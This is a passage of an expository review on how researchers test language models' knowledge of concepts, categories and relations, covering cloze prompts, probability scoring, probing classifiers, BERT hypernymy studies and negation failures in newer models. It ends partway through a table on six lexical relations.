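# Testing what language models know about concepts by asking them: properties, relations, categories and instances

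## What is being tested, and how an answer is read from a model

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Most text is written for readers who already know that robins are birds, that birds have feathers, and that a sheep is not a vehicle. Since 2019 researchers have tested how much of this conceptual knowledge language models acquire, mostly by giving a model a question or an unfinished sentence and examining its response. The same model can pass or fail on the same fact, depending on how the tester words the question and scores the answer.

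### Concepts, instances and the links between them

In this literature, a concept is a category of things, such as ROBIN or VEHICLE. Concepts are written in capitals and words in quotation marks, so "robin" is the English noun and ROBIN is the kind of bird it stands for. An instance is an individual that falls under a concept. For example, Dolly, the cloned sheep, is an instance of SHEEP. A property is something true of a concept's members, as having wool is true of sheep.

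Two relations hold the system together. Instance-of links an individual to a concept, and is-a (or subclass-of) links a concept to a more general one. A small hierarchy needs both:

Dolly → SHEEP → MAMMAL → ANIMAL

The first arrow is instance-of and the other two are is-a. A taxonomy is a hierarchy of concepts linked by is-a. Linguists use different terms for the words themselves, calling "mammal" a hypernym of "sheep" and "sheep" a hyponym of "mammal".

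Is-a is transitive. If every sheep is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, then every sheep is an animal, and nobody has to learn that separately. Any instance of SHEEP, such as Dolly, is therefore also an instance of MAMMAL and ANIMAL. Instance-of is not transitive. Dolly is an instance of SHEEP, and SHEEP is an instance of SPECIES, but Dolly is not a species.

Property inheritance is inferring that a concept has the properties of the more general concept it falls under. For example, mammals feed their young on milk, so sheep do too. Inferring that a general concept has the properties of a more specific one is unreliable, since many animals never produce milk even though mammals do. Inheritance also has exceptions when the general statement is only generally true, as when penguins don't fly even though they are birds. Property induction is a looser kind of inference, in which someone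 learns a new property of one concept and extends it to others. A person who hears that sheep carry some unfamiliar enzyme will expect it in goats more readily than in lobsters.

Psychologists treat these abilities as central because they are what concepts are for. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a test of conceptual knowledge, borrows the psychologist Gregory Murphy's description of concepts as the glue that holds our mental world together. Knowing that something is a cat connects it to every cat one has met or read about. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), another such test, gives the example of someone who knows only that Luna is a cat but can infer that Luna meows, has a tail and is a mammal. A person who could recite that cats meow but could draw no conclusion about Luna would seem to have an incomplete grasp of the concept. Misra's doctoral dissertation, *On Semantic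 Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, therefore proposes testing what models do with conceptual knowledge as well as whether they have it. How people generalise to new cases is evidence of how they have organised what they already know.

### From text to probabilities

A model's output begins as numbers. A left-to-right model, such as those of the GPT family, takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

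$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The product of many small probabilities is awkward to work with, so testers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-probability, a negative number that is closer to zero when the text is more probable.

A masked model, such as Google's BERT of 2018, receives a text with a token hidden and gives a probability to each candidate for the gap, using the words on both sides. This suits fill-in-the-blank questions, but it does not directly give the probability of a sentence. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) develops. It is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each true token when that token is hidden and all the others are visible.

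The substitute inflates the scores of rare words that are split into several tokens, which matters for tests on nouns. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. "Carnivore" has the same problem. The paper proposes hiding the later pieces of a word along with the one being scored. On a large set of sentence pairs that test grammar, this raised BERT's accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.7%, while hiding the whole word at once lowered it to 83.1%. A gap of about a point between two masked models may therefore come from the scoring formula.

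Language models begin as base models, trained only to predict text. Developers then train many of them further to follow requests, which produces instruction-tuned models such as the ones behind chatbots. An instruction-tuned model given "Is a robin a bird?" will normally just answer. A base model may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists, so the tester has to phrase the test as a text whose natural continuation is the answer.

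*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) distinguishes two ways to read an answer from a model. Direct probability measurement compares the probabilities the model assigns to statements, for instance to "The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or by "interview". Metalinguistic prompting shows the model the sentence and asks which word is likelier to come next. Prompting makes an extra demand, because the model has to report a judgement as well as assign probabilities that reflect it, and the two methods can disagree.

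Researchers mostly no longer have this choice with the strongest commercial models. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token log-probabilities for one of its models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) records that Google's Gemini supplied log-probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but not from 3.0 Pro onward, and that Anthropic's Claude never supplied them. OpenAI has withdrawn them for its reasoning models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Where log-probabilities remain, they cover only the text the model produced. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds no current closed model that gives probabilities for words the researcher chooses, which a comparison between "bird" and "tree" needs. Models with downloadable weights still provide these probabilities. Older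 tests mostly score probabilities, but a test of a current closed model has to score what the model writes.

### Prompts against trained classifiers

All of this is prompt-based probing, in which the tester reads knowledge from the model's response to text and trains nothing new. In a rival method, the researcher takes the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally, without asking it any question, and trains a second, usually small, model to predict some property from those vectors. If this probing classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property. In the version for is-a that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes, the classifier might receive the vectors for "robin" and "bird" joined together and decide whether "bird" is a hypernym of "robin".

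The classifier also learns from its training, so a high score may not be due to the language model. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained classifiers to name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same classifiers to predict those labels. Random labels reflect nothing about language, so a classifier can only memorise them. A classifier with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, while a linear classifier scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the classifier with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one, and only the linear classifier's result gives much reason to credit ELMo rather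 than the classifier.

A classifier can also find information that doesn't help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Classifiers still recovered the tense of new sentences from the networks' vectors with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When one network started from random vectors instead, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

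*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether BERT uses certain information, by erasing it from the model's vectors and checking whether word prediction got worse. A classifier could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing detailed parts of speech lowered it to 12%, compared with 56% after erasing an equal amount of information at random. So classifiers could extract both kinds of information, but only the parts of speech mattered for word prediction at that point in the network. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, warns that unchanged performance after an erasure does not prove that a model doesn't use the information. The model may hold the same information in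 several places.

These models are old and small, but finding information in a model still doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), classifiers identified with 100% accuracy which task a model was learning from examples in its prompt, yet altering the vectors at any single position never transferred the task. Transferring it required altering the vectors at nearly all positions together.

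Misra and colleagues raise a further difficulty for concepts. In the usual data, every animal breathes and grows, so the labels for "is an animal", "can breathe" and "can grow" are identical. A classifier therefore gives the same result for all three, even if the model's knowledge of each is quite different. A test sentence, by contrast, can name the one property that the tester means.

Prompts have the opposite weakness, because a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation they tested, and found that other templates sometimes did better. They concluded that such a score is a lower bound on what a model knows. This reasoning is fair for wrong answers, but a model can also produce the right word for a bad reason, so the score may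 not be a true lower bound.

### Five ways to read an answer

Testers have used five main formats. The chance level in the table is the score that blind guessing would earn.

| Format | Example | Correct when | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a blank | "A robin is a ___" | the expected word ranks first (top-1) or among the first k (top-k) | k divided by the number of candidate words |
| Comparing probabilities | "A robin can fly" against "A penguin can fly" | the true statement gets the higher log-probability | 50% |
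| Multiple choice | Is a robin (a) a bird, (b) a tree or (c) a fish? | the model picks the right option | 1 divided by the number of options |
| Yes/no | "Is a robin a bird?" | the reply agrees with the answer key | 50% |
| Free text | "What kind of thing is a robin?" | the reply matches the key, or a judge accepts it | no fixed level, usually near zero |

*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces the fill-in-the-blank sentence, or cloze prompt, to work by Taylor in 1953. Petroni and colleagues had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words, so random guessing would put the right answer first (top-1) about 0.005% of the time. They also ran a more demanding baseline, which always gives the most common answers for a relation, whatever the subject. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit by scoring each question 1 if the right answer ranks first,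 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averaging the scores. Ordering 21 options at random would score about 0.17 on average.

Blanks suit some facts badly. The expected answer has to be a single token, which rules out many properties, and "Ravens can ___" has any number of good endings. Minimal pairs avoid both problems. These are two texts that differ in one element, only one of which is true or acceptable. Misra and colleagues hold the property phrase fixed and change the concept before it, so that the score for a pair is

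$$\Delta=\log p(\text{can fly.}\mid\text{A robin})-\log p(\text{can fly.}\mid\text{A penguin})$$

The model's answer counts as correct if Δ is above zero. Scoring the same phrase both times keeps the rarity of the word "penguin" from affecting the result. Only the sign of Δ matters, so a Δ barely above zero counts as much as a large one.

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can compare the probabilities the model gives the options or ask the model to name one. Only the second works with a closed model, and a scoring program must then be able to read the reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, requires the model to return only an option's number inside a prescribed tag and counts any other reply as wrong. The difficulty of a question depends on its wrong options, or distractors. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, each question has 21 options, so random guessing would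 be right 4.8% of the time. In another, the number of options varies by question, and the average is 27.7%.

Yes/no questions are the easiest to write, but they are also the easiest to get right without knowing the answers. A model that always agrees will score 80% on a test in which 80% of the statements are true, so the proportion of true statements matters as much as the 50% expected from random guessing. One way to make the test harder is to give credit only when a model answers every question in a linked set correctly. Random guessing gets all the answers in a set of three right one time in eight.

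Free text is the closest format to how people use chatbots, and the hardest to score. "A small songbird" is a good reply to the question in the table, but a program looking for "bird" as a separate word would miss it. Some researchers give partial credit based on how close the answer is to the expected word. Cao and colleagues describe a measure based on WordNet, a database of English words, that runs from 1 for the expected word itself to 0 for a word with no path to it.

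These rules can give different results for the same model output, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after "A robin is a" a model gives "robin" a probability of 0.35, "bird" 0.20 and "tree" 0.01, and that the expected answer is "bird". The model fails on top-1 because "robin" ranks first. It passes on top-5 because the remaining 0.44 of the probability allows at most two other words above 0.20, so "bird" ranks fourth at worst. It also passes a forced choice between "bird" and "tree", since log 0.20 − log 0.01 is about 3.0 in natural logarithms, but fails if "robin" replaces "tree", because the difference is then −0.56.

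These verdicts all concern the same model. Top-1 scoring seems too harsh here, because "a robin is a robin" is true, though useless, and may reflect a tendency to repeat words more than ignorance about birds. But ranking "bird" above "tree" is an easy test, which a model could pass with only a weak association between robins and birds.

Every format also needs an answer key, the data that decide which responses count as correct. Three kinds recur:

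- Feature norms are lists of properties that people produced or verified for everyday concepts. In the CSLB norms, which Misra and colleagues use in an extended form, 123 people supplied properties for 638 concepts and left out much that was too obvious to mention.
- WordNet groups English words by sense and links the senses through hypernymy and other relations.
- Wikidata, the open knowledge base that belongs to the same family of projects as Wikipedia, stores facts about millions of individuals and concepts, with separate links for instance-of and subclass-of.

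### Three readings of a correct answer

Suppose the model correctly prefers "A robin can fly" to "A penguin can fly". There are at least three explanations, and they lead to different predictions about the next question.

The simplest possible source of a correct answer is a stored word association. "Robin" and "fly" often appear near each other in text, so one raises the probability of the other whatever the sentence means. A tester can check for this with questions where the more strongly associated word is the wrong answer. Peng and colleagues ask which item on a list is most like Dolly the sheep in kind. "UK" occurs alongside Dolly more often than "Grumpy Cat" does, but Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, is the correct answer because it is also an animal.

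The model may instead have stored the fact that robins can fly. It should then give the same answer when the question is reworded, and should not choose a distractor that merely sounds related. But the facts it has stored may be unconnected. Such a model might answer correctly that sheep are mammals and that mammals are animals, but still answer incorrectly when asked whether sheep are animals, if that statement was rare in its training text.

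On the most demanding reading, the correct answer comes from organised knowledge, in which ROBIN is related to other concepts in ways that support new inferences. To test for this, researchers need questions whose answers the model cannot have stored. They can write such questions with nonce words, which are invented words such as "wug". Misra and colleagues state that a wug is a robin and then measure how readily the model concludes that a wug can fly. The model could still get this right by association, because the word "robin" in the prompt can raise the probability of "fly". So they add a second invented creature, a dax, which is a penguin. Both bird names now appear in the prompt whichever creature the last sentence is about, so the model has to keep track of which one is the robin.

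## "A robin is a ___": fill-in-the-blank tests and the effect of wording

Between 2019 and 2021, three papers used nearly the same sentences to test whether BERT, a masked language model from 2018, knows what kind of thing a robin is, and they reached different conclusions. BERT is far behind today's models, so its scores are now only of historical interest. The disagreement is still instructive because each later paper found a flaw in how earlier researchers had asked the question or graded the answer.

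### Eighteen nouns

Psychologists had used such sentences long before. In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues ran an experiment with 18 everyday nouns, two from each of nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, turned these into blanks such as "A robin is a ___." She replaced "bass" with "salmon" because "bass" has other meanings. She also put a full stop after each blank so that BERT would predict one last word and not the start of a longer phrase. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that on another of Ettinger's test sets, which calls for common-sense inference, BERT scored 52.9% with the full stop and 3% without it.

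The right category was among BERT's five most probable words for all 18 nouns, in both sizes of the model. It came first for only seven nouns (38.9%) in the smaller model, BERT-base, and eight (44.4%) in BERT-large. Every other first choice repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Ettinger concluded that BERT is very good at linking nouns to their hypernyms.

Top-five scoring is lenient, though. For "A daisy is a", BERT-large's top five answers were daisy, rose, flower, berry and tree, in that order. "Flower" is right, but three of the others are false, and one of those, "rose", ranks above it. A model could produce a list like this if it had stored which words tend to appear with "daisy" but not which of them names its category.

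### Adding "not"

Ettinger then added "not" to the same sentences. Because "A robin is not a ___" has many true endings, she compared the probabilities of two words, the noun's own category and a wrong one, instead of scoring the top prediction. "Bird" should be more probable than "tree" after "A robin is a" and less probable after "A robin is not a". Both versions of BERT got every affirmative comparison right and every negated one wrong. BERT-large's top five predictions for "A robin is not a" were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly.

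The human brain briefly responds in a similar way. Fischler's group recorded the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which reflects how well the word fits what came before. In the negated sentences, this response indicated a better fit for the false ending, and Ettinger chose the items for that reason. People with time to think know that a robin is a bird, so this hardly justifies BERT's errors, but it does show that people's quick expectations about words can also differ from their judgements of truth.

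Another 16 items came from a 2008 experiment by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who wrote some sentences to sound natural and others less so. One natural sentence is "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", which "easy" makes true and "difficult" makes false. On natural negated sentences, BERT-base gave the true ending the higher probability 87.5% of the time and BERT-large 100%. On less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", both models scored 0% again. Ettinger thought the difference was more likely due to BERT's training data containing many statements like the natural ones than to naturalness itself.

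Her broader explanation is that a model trained to predict words relies on the cues that predict them best, and "not" is often a poor cue to the next word. That seems right for the robin sentences, since hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree". Writers usually deny things that a reader might otherwise believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". A related word is therefore a sensible guess after "is not a", but it is counted as a false statement about robins when the probabilities are compared.

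Lialin and colleagues gave the same items to more models. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on much more text, preferred the true ending in 33.3% of the negated sentences, and they described it as sensitive to negation. But that score could also come from a model that ignored "not" completely. Such a model would get a negated comparison right exactly when it got the affirmative one wrong, so its two scores would add up to 100%, as RoBERTa's do (66.7% and 33.3%). For every model in their comparison, the sum is between 83% and 111%. Some of the apparent successes are mistakes about the noun. For example, one version of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, gave "vegetable" both for "An ant is a" and for "An ant is not a". Better evidence that RoBERTa is sensitive to negation is that the large version's first choice changed in 33% of the pairs when "not" was present.

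### From 18 nouns to 576

Eighteen nouns are too few to support strong conclusions. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) kept Ettinger's nine categories and used WordNet to expand the set to 576 nouns, each with only one sense. On this larger set, the right category ranked first for 23.1% of the nouns and in the top five for 49.0%.

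Some of that drop comes from how the answers were marked. In a sample of 50 items, Ravichander and colleagues found that 14% of BERT's answers were correct hypernyms from outside the nine categories. Another 30% were very general, often naming a part of speech, as in "An imaret is a noun" (an imaret is a kind of inn). In 12%, BERT answered with part of the word itself, as in "A penknife is a pen". This is a reasonable way to guess, since it gives the right answer for words such as "steamboat".

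Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, enlarged the set in two other ways. They built 770 sentence pairs from a template and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, write another 750, which they then cleaned by hand. BERT-base's top-five score on the affirmative sentences fell from 100% to 58.4% on one set and 55.3% on the other. The original set was almost useless for ranking models, since its statistical power to separate the best two was 0.01. Shivagunde and colleagues also asked people to finish 100 sentences from each new set with one word, and these answers matched the key only 58.5% and 45.5% of the time. The best model on that measure, T5-xl, scored about 40%, which is quite respectable next to the human scores, though far below 100%.

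BERT looked somewhat better at negation on the bigger sets. Adding "not" changed its first choice in 16.7% of the original pairs, but in 53.5% and 35.9% of the pairs in the new sets. The changed answer can still be false.

Ravichander and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. They had BERT choose among only the nine category words, so it couldn't give a correct answer that was missing from the answer key. They asked each question twice, as "A robin is a ___" and as "Robins are ___". BERT chose correctly for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular, 44.1% in the plural, and 36.6% in both. It got even some common words wrong in the plural, completing "Cars are ___" with "trees".

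They argue from these figures that BERT's correct answers do not show systematic knowledge. Somebody who knows that robins are birds can use the fact however the question is worded. If BERT's correct answers reflected general knowledge of what is a kind of what, they should survive a harmless change of grammar, but for about half the nouns it classified correctly in the singular, they did not. A tester who used only the singular would therefore credit BERT with nearly twice as much as it can reliably do.

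Two further results pointed the same way. BERT was right 78.3% of the time when Wikipedia contained the noun and its category in the exact form "robin is a bird", compared with 67.5% overall. This suggested to Ravichander and colleagues that BERT might be working as a sophisticated index of phrases. But the gap is only about 11 points, and facts that Wikipedia states so plainly are likely to be familiar ones anyway. The researchers also trained a classifier on BERT's internal vectors to recognise hypernyms. It was 92.8% accurate when the hypernyms had appeared in its training data, but 58.5% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

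### Is "Robins are ___" the same question?

The argument depends on the plural being a fair paraphrase, which it may not be. The grammar calls for a noun after "A carrot is a", but many other kinds of word fit after "Carrots are". Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, found that BERT tends to continue the plural with correct words such as "grown", "eaten" and "orange". They repeated the singular and plural test on Ravichander and colleagues' nouns with BERT-large, this time letting it choose any word, and counted a noun as passed if the right category was in the top ten both times. BERT passed for 4.5% of the nouns with "A carrot is a ___" and "Carrots are ___", and for 46.0% with "___ such as a carrot" and "___ such as carrots". Both pairs make the same change from singular to plural, so most of the inconsistency came from the word "are".

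Ravichander and colleagues had allowed only nine nouns as answers, which ruled out adjectives. A person choosing among those nine would never call cars trees, but BERT spreads its probability over some 30,000 words and word pieces. If most of that probability goes to words like "fast" and "expensive", the ranking of "vehicles" and "trees" may depend on the small amounts left over. A control in the same paper supports this explanation. Ravichander and colleagues also gave BERT only the noun and a blank, as in "robin ___". Adding "is a" raised the score in the singular from 30.6% to 67.5%, but adding "are" in the plural raised it only from 39.8% to 44.1%, so "are" gave BERT very little sign that a category should follow.

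The strangest results in the paper are for word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words near it in text. Word2vec doesn't take sentences as input, so Ravichander and colleagues picked whichever of the nine category words had the vector closest to the noun's. They did the same with GloVe, a similar method.

| Method | 18 nouns, singular | 18 nouns, plural | 576 nouns, singular | 576 nouns, plural | 576 nouns, both |
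|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with "is a" or "are" | 100% | 77.8% | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| BERT with no verb | 44.4% | 55.6% | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| word2vec | 83.3% | 100% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| GloVe | 88.9% | 100% | 58.2% | 50.2% | 35.2% |
| Always the most common category | 11.1% | 11.1% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

Closeness between vectors is symmetrical, so it can show that "robin" and "bird" belong together but not that one is a kind of the other. If a method based on it gets 83% and 100% on the original nouns, then choosing among nine very different categories does not test the is-a relation, and BERT's perfect singular score is weak evidence that it has learned that relation. The consistency test has the same problem. On the 576 nouns, word2vec was right both times more often than BERT, yet nobody would credit it with a systematic grasp of taxonomy, so consistency may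 be necessary for this kind of knowledge but is not sufficient.

Word2vec does much worse when it has to find the category word among all the words in BERT's vocabulary. On the large set, it ranked the right word first for 3.5% of the nouns, compared with 23.1% for BERT. This suggests that BERT draws on something other than word similarity when any word can fill the blank. Its score of 23.1% is therefore better evidence of knowledge than the higher score of 67.5%.

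### Ten wordings for 863 nouns

Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, suspected that the sentence "A robin is a ___" did not reveal all that BERT had learned. They took 863 words in 25 categories from a 1969 study of category members, using only categories that BERT could give as a single token, and tried ten kinds of prompt on BERT-base. The table shows seven, with "daisy" as the example. The middle column counts an answer as correct only if BERT ranks the expected category first. The last column ignores repetitions of the noun and also accepts any other hypernym in WordNet.

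| Prompt | Expected category first | Any listed hypernym first, repetitions ignored |
|---|---|---|
| "A daisy is a type of ___" | 16.2% | 43.0% |
| "A daisy is a ___" | 30.3% | 46.6% |
| "My favorite ___ is a daisy" | 35.7% | 50.8% |
| "A daisy is a ___. So is a …", with the most similar word by vector | 41.2% | 53.1% |
| "A daisy smells nice. A daisy is a ___" | 42.5% | 48.2% |
| "a ___, such as a daisy" | 48.3% | 57.6% |
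| "A daisy is a ___. So is a rose", with a word from the same category | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Under strict scoring, the best wording does three times as well as the worst, but much of this difference comes from the scoring method. "A daisy is a type of" produces the answer "daisy" particularly often, and it also produces correct hypernyms other than the expected one. Adjusting for both reduces its gap from plain "is a" from 14.1 points to 3.6. Scores still range from 43.0% to 61.5% across wordings, which is a large spread for wordings that are supposed to be equivalent.

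Hanna and Mareček attribute the low score of "is a type of" to its rarity in BERT's training text. A masked model does best on the kinds of gaps it often filled in training. Writers seldom explain that a daisy is a type of flower, because readers know, but they do write "flowers such as daisies" in passing. In 1992 the linguist Marti Hearst used this "such as" pattern to collect hypernyms automatically from plain text.

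A prompt's frequency in the training text doesn't fully explain how well it works. In *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022) tested prompts by having the model rebuild the links of existing taxonomies of specialised terms from science, food, equipment and the environment. They scored each prompt by F-score, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found. "Is a type of" scored highest, at 25.5, while "is a" scored 7.4, although BERT's training text contains "is a" about 9.3 million times and "is a type of" about 14,500 times. "Is a kind of" also scored higher than "is a form of", which is three times as common. They conclude that a good prompt must first be a complete phrase that can only mean hypernymy, and that frequency helps among prompts that meet this condition.

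Perhaps a prompt works better the more reliably a category name fills its gap. Almost anything can follow "is a", whereas the word before "such as" is usually a category. This would explain why "such as" succeeded in one study and "is a" failed in the other. It does not explain why "is a type of" did so badly with everyday nouns, although marking accounts for part of that result.

The answer key also marked some correct answers wrong, such as BERT's "felony" for "embezzlement". Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 of the answers to the "such as" prompt that had counted as errors and judged 35 of them correct. From this they estimated the prompt's true score at about 66% rather than the official 48%. The same check raised "My favorite ___ is a daisy" from 35.7% to an estimated 76%, which would make it the better of the two prompts.

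Hanna and Mareček also found answers that really were wrong. On a second, harder set of 1,500 terms, the word "few" was among the top 15 answers to the "such as" prompt 438 times. It fits the grammar of phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis", but it is not a category. The "favorite" prompt gave "word" as its first answer for 305 of the 1,500 terms. Every term is a word, so this answer shows no knowledge of the particular term. The "is a type of" prompt had no such universal answer, but for the colour mauve it produced "wine", "coffee" and "grape", which are things that might be mauve. They concluded that BERT has some knowledge of hypernymy, but that they could not claim it fully understands the relation, because prompting alone could not separate understanding from memorised pairs.

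### What a best score is worth

This variation could be read in two opposite ways. On the lower-bound argument of Petroni and colleagues, if BERT can supply "flower" before "such as a daisy", it must have stored the link, even if it fails with "type of". On the other view, a model that succeeds with only one wording doesn't really know about daisies. Ravichander and colleagues warned that a skilled tester may find a template that produces answers indistinguishable from those of a model that understands.

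They also observed that people want different things from these tests. An engineer who wants to extract facts from a model can use the best prompt and ignore the rest. Someone who claims that the model understands what a bird is must also explain the failures. This distinction seems correct and resolves part of the dispute, but the evidence on each side still needs checking.

A high score is a lower bound on what a model knows only if the prompt doesn't help with the answer. Some of Hanna and Mareček's prompts do help. Their highest-scoring prompt adds a second noun from the same category, which they chose using the answer key. When they chose the second noun by vector similarity instead, the score fell from 51.7% to 41.2%. "A daisy smells nice" is also a hint, and they acknowledge that such contexts may have given clues. The "such as" prompt gives no information about the particular noun,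 so its score of 48.3% is more trustworthy than the 51.7%.

Liu and colleagues used BERT itself to add a second noun to the prompt. They first had it complete phrases like "such as dogs and ___", then put its suggestions into the question, as in "___ such as dogs and cats". Because the added nouns came from BERT, any improvement must reflect something already in the model. For some rare words the improvement was large. Asked in the plain way what a gannet is, BERT-large answered "computer", "net" and "network". When the prompt included nouns it had proposed, among them "seal", "whale" and "penguin", its first answer was "bird", so the model had stored this information but the plain question had failed to bring it out.

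This is the best support in the BERT studies for the lower-bound argument, but it is limited. Over all of Ravichander and colleagues' nouns, the extra word hardly changed how often the right category made the top ten with definition-style prompts (66.8% without it, 67.2% with it), and it lowered the score with "such as" prompts from 66.1% to 62.7%. It did more to make BERT consistent across wordings. Liu and colleagues tested six "such as"-style phrasings, including "especially" and "and other", and found that BERT had the right category in its top ten for all six 32.8% of the time without the extra word and 39.9% with it. So even with prompts that experts in hypernym extraction had refined, BERT missed the category under at least one wording for about six nouns in ten.

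Good prompts show that BERT had stored many more is-a links than "A robin is a ___" reveals. But its inconsistent answers show that its use of a link depended on wording that should make no difference. This weakness was real, though the plural test exaggerated it.

### Negation in newer models

Later models fill in "A robin is a ___" without difficulty, but negation still causes errors. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six families of open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". For each pair, they compared two possible completions, in this case "frog" and "mammal". The models were right on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts and 45% to 58% of the negated ones. A typical error was completing "An animal that cannot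 fly is a ___" with "bird".

A score near 50% looks like guessing. To see whether it was, Zhou and colleagues used a second measure. Let P be a prompt and let

$$\Delta(P)=\log p(\text{mammal}\mid P)-\log p(\text{frog}\mid P)$$

A model answers the negated prompt correctly if Δ is above zero. It is sensitive to negation if Δ is higher for the negated prompt than for the plain one, whether or not it is above zero. The models were sensitive to negation in 95% to 98% of pairs, but about half the time the increase was too small to bring Δ above zero.

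Zhou and colleagues traced the shortfall to the later layers of the network, where some components promote words that are merely related to the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling these components raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because they reported the best result over all the layers they tried, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. But the experiment supports the lower-bound argument in a way the BERT studies did not, by showing through intervention, without any rewording, that a wrong answer can hide partly correct processing. A pass-or-fail comparison like Ettinger's would have missed that processing in these models.

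Commercial models make the same kind of error. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions from six existing tests of facts, reasoning and image understanding, and gave half of them to eight models. When a model answered a question correctly, they asked the question again with a negation, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer in 52% of these cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The eight models ranged from 37% to 71%.

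When a chatbot answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", it may be reacting too weakly to "not", as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Yoon and colleagues' analysis of open models points to this cause. The chatbot could also be treating "not" as a slip, since their questions were grammatical and unambiguous but not necessarily natural. In one model, however, a component that helps retrieve the original answer normally gives about 37% of its attention to the word that identifies it, here "Spain". Adding "not" cut this to 8.6% when the model went on to answer correctly, but only to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. Repetition was also more common when the model had been more confident of its original answer, whereas a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital can more easily leave it out.

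The weakness seems fairly easy to fix. Yoon and colleagues trained one model, Gemma 3-12B, on negated questions from a single source, with stronger corrections where it had been more confident. It then changed its answer in 97% of cases on that source, up from 58%, and in 85% on the other five, up from 47%. Its general abilities stayed almost the same.

Recent evidence about rewording in general is scarcer, and none of these 2026 experiments repeats the singular and plural test. The form of a negation still matters, though. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tested reasoning with expressions of probability, found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the separate word "not".

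## Parts, opposites and synonyms: comparing relations with human answers

Is-a is only one of the relations between words. A wall is part of a building, "question" is the opposite of "answer", and "reply" means nearly the same as "answer". In 2024 Cao and colleagues tested models on six such relations and gave people the same unfinished sentences. People's answers show how hard the sentences are. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 3, so their scores are out of date, though models from 2026 still have trouble with some of the same relations.

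### Six relations, forty prompts

| Relation | What belongs in the blank | Example of a prompt | Accepted answers per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | a more general term | "a robin is a kind of a ___" (bird) | 8.9 |
| Hyponymy | a more specific term | "a bird, such as a ___" (robin) | 20.5 |
| Holonymy | the whole that a part belongs to | "a wall is a part of a ___" (building) | 2.5 |
| Meronymy | a part of the whole | "a building has a ___" (wall) | 2.9 |
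| Antonymy | an opposite | "an answer is the opposite of a ___" (question) | 1.1 |
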